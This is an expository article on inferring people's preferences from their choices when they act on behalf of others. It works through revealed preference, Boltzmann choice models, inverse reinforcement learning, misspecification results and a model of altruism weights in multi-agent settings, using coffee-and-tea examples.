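# Inferring preferences from behavior performed on behalf of someone else

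## Acting for others, and how preferences are inferred from behavior

Inferring preferences from behavior means working out what people want from what they do. Economists do this with purchases, streaming services with viewing histories, and machine learning researchers with recorded demonstrations, such as the routes drivers take through a city. The inference is simplest when people act for themselves, but they often act for others. Suppose a woman buys a Spanish cookbook from an online shop. She may have taken up cooking, or she may be buying a birthday present for her sister, who has. The shop's record is the same either way. The purchase is evidence of the woman's own taste if the book is for her, but if it is a present, it is evidence of what she believes her sister's taste to be, and leaves open whether she would want the book herself.

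The woman at the checkout is the *actor*, the person whose behavior someone observes. The *beneficiary* is the person whose wants or welfare the action is supposed to serve: the woman herself on the first reading, her sister on the second. Some actions also have a *principal*, a person or organization that assigns the task. The term comes from economics. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the typical principal in that field as an employer who sets incentives so that an employee will maximize the employer's profit. That employer is both principal and beneficiary. When a hospital employs a doctor, the hospital is the principal and the patient is the beneficiary.

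### Four cases

| Case | Who chooses | Whose aim the choice serves | Who pays | Who receives the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The giver | The recipient's, as the giver understands it | The giver | The recipient |
| Errand | The person running it, within the request | That of the person who asked | Usually the person who asked | The person who asked |
| Delegated task | The worker, within the assignment | The principal's, or that of a beneficiary whom the principal has in view | The principal, who usually pays the worker too | The principal or the beneficiary |
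| Shared account | Whichever member is using it | Usually that member's own | The account holder, or the members jointly | Usually that member |

If a woman buys her sister a cookbook, what we can infer about either one's preferences depends on whether it was a gift or an errand. If the sister asked for an exact title, she made the choice, so the purchase is good evidence of what she wants and almost no evidence of what the buyer likes. If she asked only for "something Spanish", the buyer had to use her own judgment, which makes the errand more like a gift. A son typing a question into a chatbot for his mother can likewise do anything from copying her words to guessing at her problem.

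Wages, instructions and the wish to keep a job influence what people choose when they do delegated work. An office manager who orders forty identical gray chairs may dislike gray. The order reflects a budget, her employer's policy and perhaps a view of what the staff will tolerate, and it may not reflect her own taste at all.

The shared account is different in kind. Nobody on it needs to be acting for anybody else. A father watches a war film, his daughter watches cartoons an hour later, and each of them is both actor and beneficiary. An analyst who had either one's viewing alone could read it in the ordinary way. Only the record merges them. With the cookbook, the shop knows who acted and lacks the fact of whom the action was for; with the family's viewing history, the streaming service does not know who acted. (The two problems can also occur together, as when the father puts on a cartoon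 for his daughter.)

### From choices to preferences

The economic theory of revealed preference gives a precise form to the idea that choices reveal preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces it to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists never went that far, but they kept a method for deriving a ranking from observed choices. In its simplest version, a person counts as ranking X at least as high as Y if she chose X from a set that also contained Y.

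For such rankings to make sense, choices have to be consistent. The usual requirement, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, is roughly that someone who picks X over Y should not pick Y over X on another occasion when both are available. People can violate it out of consideration for others. The encyclopedia's example is Erna, a dinner guest who declines dessert when the choice is between the last apple in the bowl and nothing, but would take the apple if there were an orange as well. She likes apples in both cases, but thinks it impolite to take the last piece of fruit.

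The cookbook buyer can violate the axiom more simply. In March she chooses a thriller over a cookbook for herself, and in June she chooses the same cookbook over the same thriller for her sister. Both choices are sensible, and they contradict each other only if one assumes that they reflect a single person's taste.

People are somewhat inconsistent even when they shop for themselves, so statistical work replaces the strict axiom with a rule about probabilities. Under *Boltzmann-rational choice*, a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that she takes better options more often but not always. For two options A and B with values V(A) and V(B):

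P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / (exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B)))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she is tossing a coin, and as β grows she almost never takes the worse one. With β = 1, a value gap of 1 in favor of A means that she picks A about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to 88 percent. Only the gap matters. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

log (P(A) / P(B)) = β·(V(A) − V(B))

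so an analyst who knows how often she picks each option, and who knows or fixes β, can read off the difference in value between them. How much she likes either one remains unknown, because adding the same amount to both values changes nothing that anyone could observe.

Economics and machine learning have separate histories but use the same formula, which economists call the multinomial logit model and machine-learning researchers call the softmax. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economists' account, people always choose the option that is best for them, but some of their choices look random because they know things the observer does not. Early Bayesian work in machine learning instead treated the randomness as error by the chooser.

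At least in the standard model, the hidden considerations cannot include the sister's taste. Rawat and Rust's shocks average out to zero for every option and do not persist from one choice to the next, whereas her taste pushes the buyer toward the same kind of book every birthday. If the model has no separate term for her taste, the estimate of the buyer's own taste will include it.

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) uses Bayes' rule to turn observed choices into beliefs about values. The method starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate account of what the person values. The choice rule then gives the probability of the observed behavior under each candidate, and multiplying the two and rescaling yields the posterior, the updated probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a customer values cookbooks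 over thrillers by 1 and that she values thrillers over cookbooks by 1, with β = 1 in both cases. One cookbook purchase multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by e, about 2.7, and raises its probability from 50 to 73 percent. After three cookbooks and no thrillers, it is 95 percent. If all three had been presents, the calculation would be the same, and the analyst would be just as confident that the customer prefers cookbooks, even though she had chosen them for someone else's taste.

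Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also found that the method can determine preferences accurately when the person observed acts suboptimally by her own standards. The choice rule uses β to allow for mistakes in pursuing one's own goals, but it does not allow for someone competently pursuing another person's goals.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Buying a book is a single decision, but much behavior comes in sequences, where each step changes what is possible next. Researchers usually model such sequences as a Markov decision process. It consists of *states* (the situations a person can be in), *actions* (what she can do in each), probabilities for which state comes next, and a *reward*, a number for how good it is to take a given action in a given state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. For a driver crossing a city, the state might be the current junction,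 the action a choice of road, and the reward a score that falls with minutes lost and rises with, say, pleasant scenery. The Boltzmann rule still applies, except that the value of an action now includes the discounted value of everything it leads to as well as its immediate reward.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error, starts from a known reward and looks for good behavior. Ng and Russell posed the reverse problem, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in 2000. In the abridged version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, the learner starts from "measurements of an [actor]'s behavior over time" and has to work out which reward function that behavior optimizes. The bracketed word is their substitution.

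The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. They also cite a 2008 study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, in which Ziebart and colleagues predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes they had held back for testing. A taxi driver with a passenger chooses a route at least partly for someone else, and the passenger's hurry, the fare and the driver's own dislike of a certain bridge may all affect the choice. This hardly matters for predicting the route with the next passenger, since the same mix of influences will apply again, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who used the inferred reward to plan the driver's own way home.

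Predictive success is therefore weak evidence of whose preferences a reward function captures. Even when people act only for themselves, many reward functions fit the same behavior. The abstract of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this degeneracy and treats it as a key issue. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere. Someone with that reward is indifferent between all outcomes, so any behavior counts as optimal. The Boltzmann rule excludes that solution unless the person chooses at random, but others remain. Rawat and Rust show that one can always set each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function reproduces her behavior perfectly but in general differs from her true reward. The error shows up when circumstances change,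 because two reward functions that predict the same behavior today can predict different behavior if, for instance, a road closes.

Some further assumption is needed to narrow down the possible rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the central one a behavioral model, which states how a person's actions depend on her reward, and examines whether a slightly wrong model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The Boltzmann rule is one such model. Researchers have mostly worried about how well it describes people's competence. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls near-optimal demonstration the fundamental assumption of IRL and says it tends to fail in robotics because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to coordinate, and human attention is limited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues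 relax a different part of the model by allowing that a person who knows a robot is watching may act inefficiently on purpose to teach it.

These questions about how well, or how instructively, someone acts all assume that the person observed is the person whose reward the method learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to addressing this assumption with an example about coffee. People's behavior in the morning often shows that they want coffee, and a robot could learn this through IRL, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. They instead give the robot the fixed objective of serving the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This settles whose reward the robot should pursue, but it still assumes that the person who makes the coffee will drink it.

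### Own reward and effective reward

When that premise fails, "reward" can mean two things. A person's *own reward* is how good outcomes are for her, leaving aside concern for others, duty and payment. Her *effective reward* is everything that drives her choice, including those three. If the cookbook was a present, buying it may leave the buyer's own reward unchanged, or lower it by the price of the book, but its effective reward was high enough for her to buy it. The office manager's choice of chairs is similar, except that wages and duty motivate it instead of affection.

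Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether one notion of preference can describe both what a person chooses and what is good for her. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes a passage in which Sen, an economist, distinguishes two ways of caring about others. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because your own welfare suffers too. If it leaves you no worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. A woman who buys her sister a birthday book because she enjoys her sister's delight acts from sympathy. One who finds birthdays tedious but buys the book because she thinks sisters should acts from commitment, and for Sen, choices like hers show that what a person chooses can differ from what is good for her. Both motives count toward effective reward but not own reward. Own reward is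 therefore narrower than welfare in Sen's sense, because it excludes the pleasure the first woman takes in her sister's delight.

Sen wanted economists to recognize several notions of preference. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, shares Sen's distrust of revealed preference but argues for a single overall notion, together with a careful analysis of the factors behind it. Effective reward is close to Hausman's overall preference, and own reward is one of the factors behind it. Both views still face a difficulty described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Because people choose partly out of concern for others and loyalty to traditions or moral ideas, a single concept of preference will not fit both their choices and their welfare well.

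IRL infers reward from choices, so at best it recovers the actor's effective reward in the circumstances where she was observed. Applied without error to the cookbook purchase, it would correctly find that the woman placed a high value on buying a Spanish cookbook that week. But the shop would need to know her own reward to decide whether to show her another one, and her sister's reward to predict whether her sister would welcome a second.

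## What a standard learner concludes when the actor serves someone else

Suppose the woman with the cookbook also buys coffee or tea from the shop, choosing one packet at a time. She prefers coffee to tea by 1 unit, and her sister prefers tea to coffee by 2. Forty percent of the packets are presents for the sister, and the woman chooses these exactly as her sister would. (Real givers guess less well, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.) All the choices follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and the shop's record does not show whom each packet is for.

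The probability that she buys tea is then:

- for herself, 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.269
- for her sister, 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881
- overall, 0.6 × 0.269 + 0.4 × 0.881 ≈ 0.514

An analyst who assumes every purchase reflects one person's taste computes the log odds of tea, log(0.514 / 0.486) ≈ 0.055, and concludes that the customer is almost indifferent, with a very slight preference for tea. This describes neither sister, since the buyer would pick coffee for herself nearly three times in four and her sister would pick tea nearly nine times in ten.

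The estimate of 0.055 also differs from the average of the two tastes, which favors tea by 0.2 when weighted by purchases. The estimate is lower because someone who already picks tea 88 percent of the time cannot pick it much more often, however much she likes it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when something unrecorded affects choices, a model with a single utility for each option ranks the options by how often they beat the others on average (a voting rule called the Borda count), which can differ from the ranking by average utility. If presents made up 30 percent of the packets and the sister preferred tea by 5 units, the average taste would favor tea by 0.8, but the woman would buy tea only 49 percent of the time and the model would rank coffee first. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the unrecorded influence hidden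 context, and their examples include the day of the week and the identity of the person choosing. They do not mention beneficiaries, but an unrecorded beneficiary fits their definition.

Collecting more purchases does not help. If the share of tea stays at 51.4 percent and the analyst starts with no view either way, the analyst's probability that the customer prefers tea rises to 61 percent after 100 purchases, 81 percent after 1,000 and 99.7 percent after 10,000. The analyst all but rules out the buyer's actual taste much sooner. Starting from even odds between "prefers coffee by 1" and "indifferent", the analyst typically reaches odds of about 800 to 1 in favor of indifference after 50 packets.

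Statisticians know this pattern. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) showed that when every hypothesis under consideration is false, the posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on the one closest to the true distribution of the data. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) points out that the closest parameter value may not be the one the analyst wants to know.

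*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the model cannot reproduce the observed behavior, from behavioral misspecification, where the behavior came from a different decision process than the model assumes. The coffee and tea record has only the behavioral problem. With only two drinks to choose from, a single customer who prefers tea by 0.055 would buy tea exactly as often as the record shows, so no test of fit could expose the mistake.

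Offering more drinks might reveal it. Suppose the shop adds cocoa, which each sister likes exactly as much as coffee. A one-person model fitted to choices between pairs of drinks predicts that the woman will buy tea 35 percent of the time when all three are on the shelf. She would actually buy it 41 percent of the time, because cocoa competes mainly with the coffee she buys for herself.

### Other explanations of the same record

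An analyst who learns that some packets are presents could fit a two-person model instead. But the record supplies only one number, the share of tea, and the model has three unknowns: the share of presents and the two tastes. All of these combinations produce tea 51.4 percent of the time:

| Share of presents | Buyer's own taste | Sister's taste |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Coffee by 1 | Tea by 2 |
| 60% | Tea by 2 | Coffee by 1 |
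| 50% | Coffee by 1.76 | Tea by 2 |
| 80% | Coffee by 1 | Tea by 0.30 |
| 0% | Tea by 0.055 | Anything |

Adding products can help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, studied records that mix two tastes, each following the Boltzmann rule. They proved that with at least five products, choices between pairs determine both tastes and the mixing share, except in a negligible set of cases. Counting the unknowns suggests why five matters. With n products, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise frequencies and 2n − 1 unknowns. Four products therefore give six frequencies for seven unknowns, and five products give ten frequencies for nine unknowns.

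*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an exception with four products and two people who choose without any randomness, each making half the choices. If one person ranks the products a, b, c, d and the other ranks them b, a, d, c, the data look the same as they would if the rankings were b, a, c, d and a, b, d, c, even when people choose among three products at a time.

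A more important limit for the shop is that the theorem recovers the two tastes only up to reordering. The analyst learns that one taste favors coffee and the other tea, but not which is the buyer's. The analyst could tell which by assuming that people shop mostly for themselves, but that assumption may well be false for a personal assistant or a parent of four.

If the analyst somehow knows the share of presents and both tastes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular packet was a present:

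P(present | tea) = (0.4 × 0.881) / 0.514 ≈ 0.69

P(present | coffee) = (0.4 × 0.119) / 0.486 ≈ 0.10

Guessing that all the tea was for the sister and all the coffee for the buyer would be right 79 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for guessing that everything was for the buyer. It would still misattribute about three in ten packets of tea. The guess also depends on assumptions about who prefers tea and what share of the packets are presents. If the buyer is the tea drinker and 60 percent of the packets are presents, the two probabilities become 31 and 90 percent, and the same purchases support the opposite guess.

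### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

The one-person model still works for deciding how much tea to stock, just as the reward inferred from taxi drivers is good enough for predicting their next routes. The mistake becomes apparent when circumstances change.

| Change | Tea share the one-person model predicts | Actual tea share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
| Presents rise to 70% of purchases | 51% | 70% |
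| The woman buys only for herself | 51% | 27% |
| A price rise makes tea worth 1 unit less to either sister | 28% | 36% |

The last row may be surprising, since the share of presents has not changed. The model treats the customer as nearly indifferent, and a higher price easily puts off a nearly indifferent customer. Both sisters have stronger preferences, so fewer purchases switch than the model predicts.

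*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to improve models of human choice assume that the way a person chooses stays fixed over time. A woman who buys more presents for her sister in December violates that assumption even if neither sister's taste changes.

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains such failures with an example in which someone infers which drinks consumers like from what they buy. The data leave out the temperature, and people want cold drinks on warm days. The model may then infer utilities that are closer together, so that random noise can account for the switching, or it may attribute the switching to a recorded variable that happens to track the temperature. Steinhardt does not discuss presents, but they can have both effects. The near-indifference in the coffee and tea record is an instance of the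 first. The second occurs if the sister's birthday is in May and the model includes the month, because the analyst will then conclude that the buyer develops a taste for tea every May.

Utility is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly. A model fitted to purchases is chosen for how well it predicts purchases, so if it is wrong about what produces them, it may not recover the true utility. Steinhardt and Evans apply this to IRL. They describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99 percent of the time, but will wrongly predict that she will continue the task when a shortcut to the goal appears. They discuss mistakes about a person's available actions, knowledge and long-term plans, and add that there are probably other sources of error. They don't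 list mistakes about whom the person is acting for, but their general argument covers them.

Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred utility by how well it predicts behavior across many different situations, including hypothetical ones. This would work for the coffee drinker, as long as she chooses for herself in some of those situations. But Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. A theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior well in many situations and may still be false. Similarly, a woman might drink tea in every situation anyone could arrange because her sister likes company at teatime. A theory that she prefers tea would always predict her choice correctly, but she might prefer coffee if her sister's wishes were set aside.

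Modeling the hidden cause of someone's choices can reverse a conclusion about what they prefer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a simulated person who ends up at a donut store twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that she prefers donuts. The paper's own model allows for temptation as she walks past the donut store, and gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Adding the sister to the coffee and tea model has the same kind of effect, but Evans and colleagues model only causes within one person, namely false beliefs and temptation.

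### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyzes how wrong a model of behavior can be before the inferred reward is wrong too, assuming unlimited data. The learner finds a reward that would produce the observed behavior if the assumed model were true. The model tolerates a given error if that reward is always equivalent to the person's true reward. Equivalence can mean that both rewards have the same best course of action or, more strictly, that they rank all possible courses of action in the same order.

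If the analyst only needs to find the best course of action, the Boltzmann model can be wrong in many ways and still be adequate. It requires that a person's most likely action in every situation is also the best one by her own reward. The buyer doesn't meet this requirement, since coffee is best for her and she buys tea 51 percent of the time. If presents had made up less than 38 percent of her purchases, she would have bought mostly coffee, and the analyst would have identified her favorite drink, though not how strongly she prefers it. (At 30 percent, the inferred preference for coffee is 0.19 instead of 1.) But Skalse and Abate's guarantee has to hold for any taste she might have, and however few the presents, a buyer with a weak enough preference for coffee would buy mostly tea. Skalse and Abate do not consider beneficiaries, but by their criterion the tea-loving sister is enough to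 void the guarantee.

If the learner must get the whole ranking right, the only error its model can have is a wrong value of β. With two drinks and few presents, the sister's influence can look like a low β, because the record resembles that of a coffee drinker who chooses carelessly. With more products it usually can't, because changing β scales all the gaps between products by the same factor, while the sister's taste raises some products relative to others.

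### When a small modeling error stays small

Skalse and Abate count a reward as either equivalent or not. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one. They first consider actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person whose behavior differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the example in their proof changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

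Under a further condition, called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of behavior. Strong log-concavity means that when the logarithm of each choice's probability is plotted against the strength of the person's taste, the curve always bends downward by at least some minimum amount.

This condition can fail when some purchases are presents, as it does in the coffee and tea example. However much the woman comes to like coffee, tea will make up at least 35 percent of her purchases, because that much is for her sister. The curve for tea therefore flattens out, and it is already bending upward at her actual taste, so Hong and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to her.

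The error can be small if presents are rare. When they make up 5 percent of purchases, the one-person model infers a preference for coffee of 0.85, close to the true value of 1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a reward near a person's true one would explain their behavior, the inferred reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behavior does, apart from estimation error. That condition seems to fit a customer who buys an occasional present. When presents make up 40 percent of purchases, however, the reward that explains the record is more than one unit away from the buyer's own.

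Hong and colleagues' experiments also support optimism, at least about errors of competence. They simulated shortsighted people and people who misjudge how their surroundings respond to them, and collected data from ten human players of a lunar landing game. The inferred reward was more accurate when the assumed model was closer to actual behavior. The players were all pursuing the game's objective, so the experiments do not test what happens when someone acts for another person. Hong and colleagues do remark that reward learning "does not specify *whose* reward to learn", but they mean whose values a system should serve, not whose preferences an observed action reflects.

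### Any reward fits any behavior

These results all assume a model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without one. They divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into actions. Their "no free lunch" theorem says that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behavior. The proof is trivial, because a planner can produce the observed behavior whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows everything she would do. Anyone who acts on a guess about her reward therefore risks a loss of at least half the maximum possible.

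Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the silly ones, because some of the silly ones are among the simplest. One pairs the reward of zero everywhere with a planner that simply produces her behavior. Another reverses both halves of a sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is systematically bad at getting it. This reversed explanation is hardly more complicated than the sensible one.

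Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss acting for others, but their theorem covers it, since a planner can be any rule, including "choose what my sister would like". A planner that ignores the person's own reward is mainly of theoretical interest when she is acting for herself, but it is ordinary when she is acting for someone else. If a woman bought drinks only as presents and chose them purely by her sister's taste, she would buy the same drinks whatever she liked herself, and her purchase record would contain no information about her own taste.

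Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that these cannot come from observation alone. It is easier to learn who a purchase is for, since a gift receipt or a question at the checkout would often reveal it. Seeing how the same person chooses in different groups can also help. But an analyst who knows that a buyer chose a packet of tea for her sister still has to assume something about how well the buyer knows her sister's taste, and how closely she follows it, before treating the tea as evidence of what the sister wants.

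## Separating a person's own preferences from concern for others

A woman makes tea whenever her sister visits. She may like tea, or she may prefer coffee but make tea because her sister likes it. Observing more of the sister's visits will not distinguish these explanations, but observing visits from other people might, because the guests' tastes differ while the woman's stays the same. To make this inference, an analyst needs a model of how concern for others affects choices.

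### Concern as a weight

The usual model takes the actor's own reward and adds other people's own rewards, multiplied by a *concern weight*, λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to groups of any size. In a group of n people, the effective reward R of person i is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of r over the other n − 1 people)

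where r is own reward. With λ = 0, she ignores the others. With λ = 1, their average reward matters as much to her as her own. With λ = −1, it matters as much but in the opposite direction, so she would give up almost a unit of her own reward to make the others a unit worse off.

Suppose, as before, that the woman prefers coffee by 1 unit and her sister prefers tea by 2. They share one pot, and the woman chooses what goes in it. Her effective preference for tea is −1 + 2λ, so with β = 1 she makes tea this often:

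| λ | Effective preference | Share of tea |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Coffee by 3 | 5% |
| 0 | Coffee by 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | None | 50% |
| 1 | Tea by 1 | 73% |

The model also covers presents. The woman does not drink the tea she gives away, so her own taste does not affect the choice, and her effective preference for tea is 2λ. With λ = 1 she chooses exactly as her sister would, as the earlier example assumed. With λ = 0.5 she picks tea 73 percent of the time instead of 88 percent, and an analyst who saw only her presents could not tell whether she cared less or her sister's taste was weaker.

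For a given λ, each other person counts less in a larger group because the others' rewards are averaged. In a group of four, someone with λ = 1 counts each of the other three a third as much as herself, and she would need λ = 3 to count everyone equally. If everybody in a group of n people has λ = n − 1, they all share the same effective reward and the group is fully cooperative. If everybody has λ = −1, their effective rewards add up to zero, so one person can gain only if others lose.

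The formula is much older than its use in machine learning. Villin and Dimitrakakis take the scale from Jack Sawyer, who proposed in 1966 to measure altruism as the weight a person places on others' welfare. They also cite Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 study, *Understanding social preferences with simple tests*, which found that people tend to increase the total payoff even at a personal cost. In experiments with money, the experimenter can assume that both people want more of it, so λ is the main unknown, whereas an analyst watching someone make tea doesn't know λ or either person's tastes.

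### Why one group leaves rewards ambiguous

If the woman makes tea for her sister 73 percent of the time, she may prefer coffee by 1 and have λ = 1, prefer tea by 1 and have λ = 0, or prefer tea by 3 and have λ = −1. In the last case, she would make tea 95 percent of the time if she considered only her own preference, but she makes it less often to spite her sister.

Villin and Dimitrakakis analyze longer interactions, in which several people act at once and their actions together determine what happens next. They assume that everyone follows the Boltzmann rule given how the others behave, a situation that game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium. For each action a person can take in each situation, this implies

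(1/β) × log P(action) = own reward + λ × others' average expected reward + change in prospects

The change in prospects is the discounted value of the situation the action is likely to lead to, minus the value of the current one. The analyst can work out the left side from behavior if β is known, but everything on the right side is unknown.

The middle term is the same whatever she does, because in this model another person's reward at any moment depends only on the situation and that person's own action. Her concern therefore affects her choices only through the situations her actions help bring about. A cook who puts a tomato where her colleague can reach it gains nothing right away, but she improves the colleague's prospects, which raises her own effective reward if λ is positive.

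Even an analyst who knew everyone's λ could not recover each person's own rewards from the behavior of a single group. Suppose a cook's only real reward comes from delivering soup. The analyst could wrongly infer that she also gets a bonus when the pot becomes full and an equal penalty, adjusted for discounting, when someone empties it. These additions change the total reward of every possible plan by the same amount, so she would behave the same way with or without them. This is called potential-based shaping, and it causes the same ambiguity in IRL for one person acting alone. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that it also applies to groups, where the size of the additions depends on how the other members behave.

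### What a second group adds

In the tea example, the analyst can separate the woman's own taste from her concern for others by observing her with different guests. Suppose the analyst knows that her sister prefers tea by 2 and her friend prefers coffee by 1. If the woman herself prefers coffee by 1 and has λ = 1, her effective preference for tea is −1 + 2 = 1 when her sister visits and −1 − 1 = −2 when her friend does. She makes tea 73 percent of the time for her sister and 12 percent for her friend, and the analyst can infer the two effective preferences from these shares. Subtracting one from the other cancels her own taste and leaves a difference of 3. The guests' tastes also differ by 3, so the analyst can conclude that λ = 1 and that she prefers coffee by 1.

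If the friend had liked tea as much as the sister does, the second record would have matched the first, and the analyst would have learned nothing from it.

The false account of the cook can fail in a similar way when she gets a new colleague. In the model, her own reward depends only on the situation and her action, so the account has to assign the bonus for a full pot to her actions, according to how likely each one is to get the pot filled. Putting a tomato within reach of her colleague would earn her most of the bonus if the colleague is helpful, but almost none if the colleague ignores tomatoes. Her own reward function cannot give the same action two different values in the same situation, so if the false account fits her behavior with the first colleague, it will not fit her behavior with the second.

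Villin and Dimitrakakis state precisely how different the two groups have to be. A false account can include a separate adjustment to the person's prospects for each situation in each group, so S situations allow 2S adjustments. Each action in each situation gives an equation, because the adjustments in both groups must imply the same own reward for that action. The *rank condition* requires 2S − 1 of these equations to be independent, which leaves only the freedom to add a constant everywhere, and that has no effect on any choice. In a game with 512 situations, for example, there would be 1,024 adjustments, and 1,023 equations would have to be independent.

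This condition is hard to meet. It fails if the companions in both groups behave alike, or if their behavior doesn't affect what happens next. It also fails if just one feature of the situation changes in the same way regardless of the company. For example, if nobody else can affect whether a cook is holding a plate, her behavior with any colleague will be consistent with a bonus for picking up a plate that she loses when she puts it down.

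When one person meets the condition and doesn't care about the others (λ = 0), observing her in two groups is enough to determine her own reward up to a constant. If she does care about them, some ambiguity remains, because an error in their inferred rewards can offset an error in hers. Observing everyone in two sufficiently different groups resolves this. In a two-player game, this takes only three people, since each can play with both of the others.

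So far, the analyst has known every λ. The main theorem drops this assumption, and it turns out that no further data are necessary. If each person appears in two groups that satisfy the rank condition, the analyst can determine λ exactly and own rewards up to a constant. The proof supposes that the analyst has the wrong λ for someone and looks for another error that could hide the mistake:

- An error about her prospects cannot hide it, because the rank condition allows only constant changes to these, and the effect of a wrong λ varies with the situation.
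- An error about her own reward would have to cancel a different amount in each group, because her companions differ.
- An error about the others' rewards could work for her. If the analyst's λ is twice the true one, for instance, halving everyone else's rewards restores the fit. But then the analyst's account no longer fits what those other people do.

The proof assumes that the others' expected rewards vary between situations. If the woman's guests did not mind what they drank, her choices would be the same whether or not she cared about them.

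The last step of the proof shows why the analyst needs to observe the beneficiaries as well as the actor. The woman's choices depend on both how much she cares about her sister and how strongly her sister feels about tea, so the analyst needs the sister's own choices to separate the two.

### Tests in simulated games

Villin and Dimitrakakis note that the rank condition is hard to check and that analysts can rarely decide who meets whom. They therefore developed Bayesian methods that use data from whatever groups are available and also estimate β. The *direct method* tries candidate values for everyone's own reward and λ, computes how such people would behave in equilibrium, and compares this with the observed behavior. The *two-step method* first estimates how each person behaves, then looks for own rewards and values of λ under which each person's behavior is close to a Boltzmann response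 to the others' behavior. It is much faster because it avoids computing equilibria.

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 situations and five actions. The players came from a pool of four, which allowed four different groups, and had values of λ between −5 and 5. Every method received 200 recorded games of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four. Villin and Dimitrakakis also adapted two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to the λ model. These could use only one group, but were told the true β. The table gives the squared error in λ, on a scale where random guessing scores 1:

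| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

With the two-step method, observing the players in several groups reduced the error in λ by a factor of about fifteen and the error in the players' own rewards by a factor of about seven, for the same total amount of data.

The direct method, however, did well with a single group. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns what behavior alone can determine. A Bayesian method also uses a prior, which may happen to favor the right rewards. In a separate test, Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over own rewards nearly uniform, and the estimates of those rewards became no better than guesses. The direct method also had an advantage because it assumed exactly the kind of equilibrium play that had produced the data.

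The method's success did not carry over to four-player games, where its estimates got worse as the amount of data grew, probably because equilibria became harder to fit. Each group in those games was drawn from six people, and Villin and Dimitrakakis found it extremely difficult to infer preferences from one group. Using as few as five groups helped substantially, but adding more had a drawback because each group then supplied less data.

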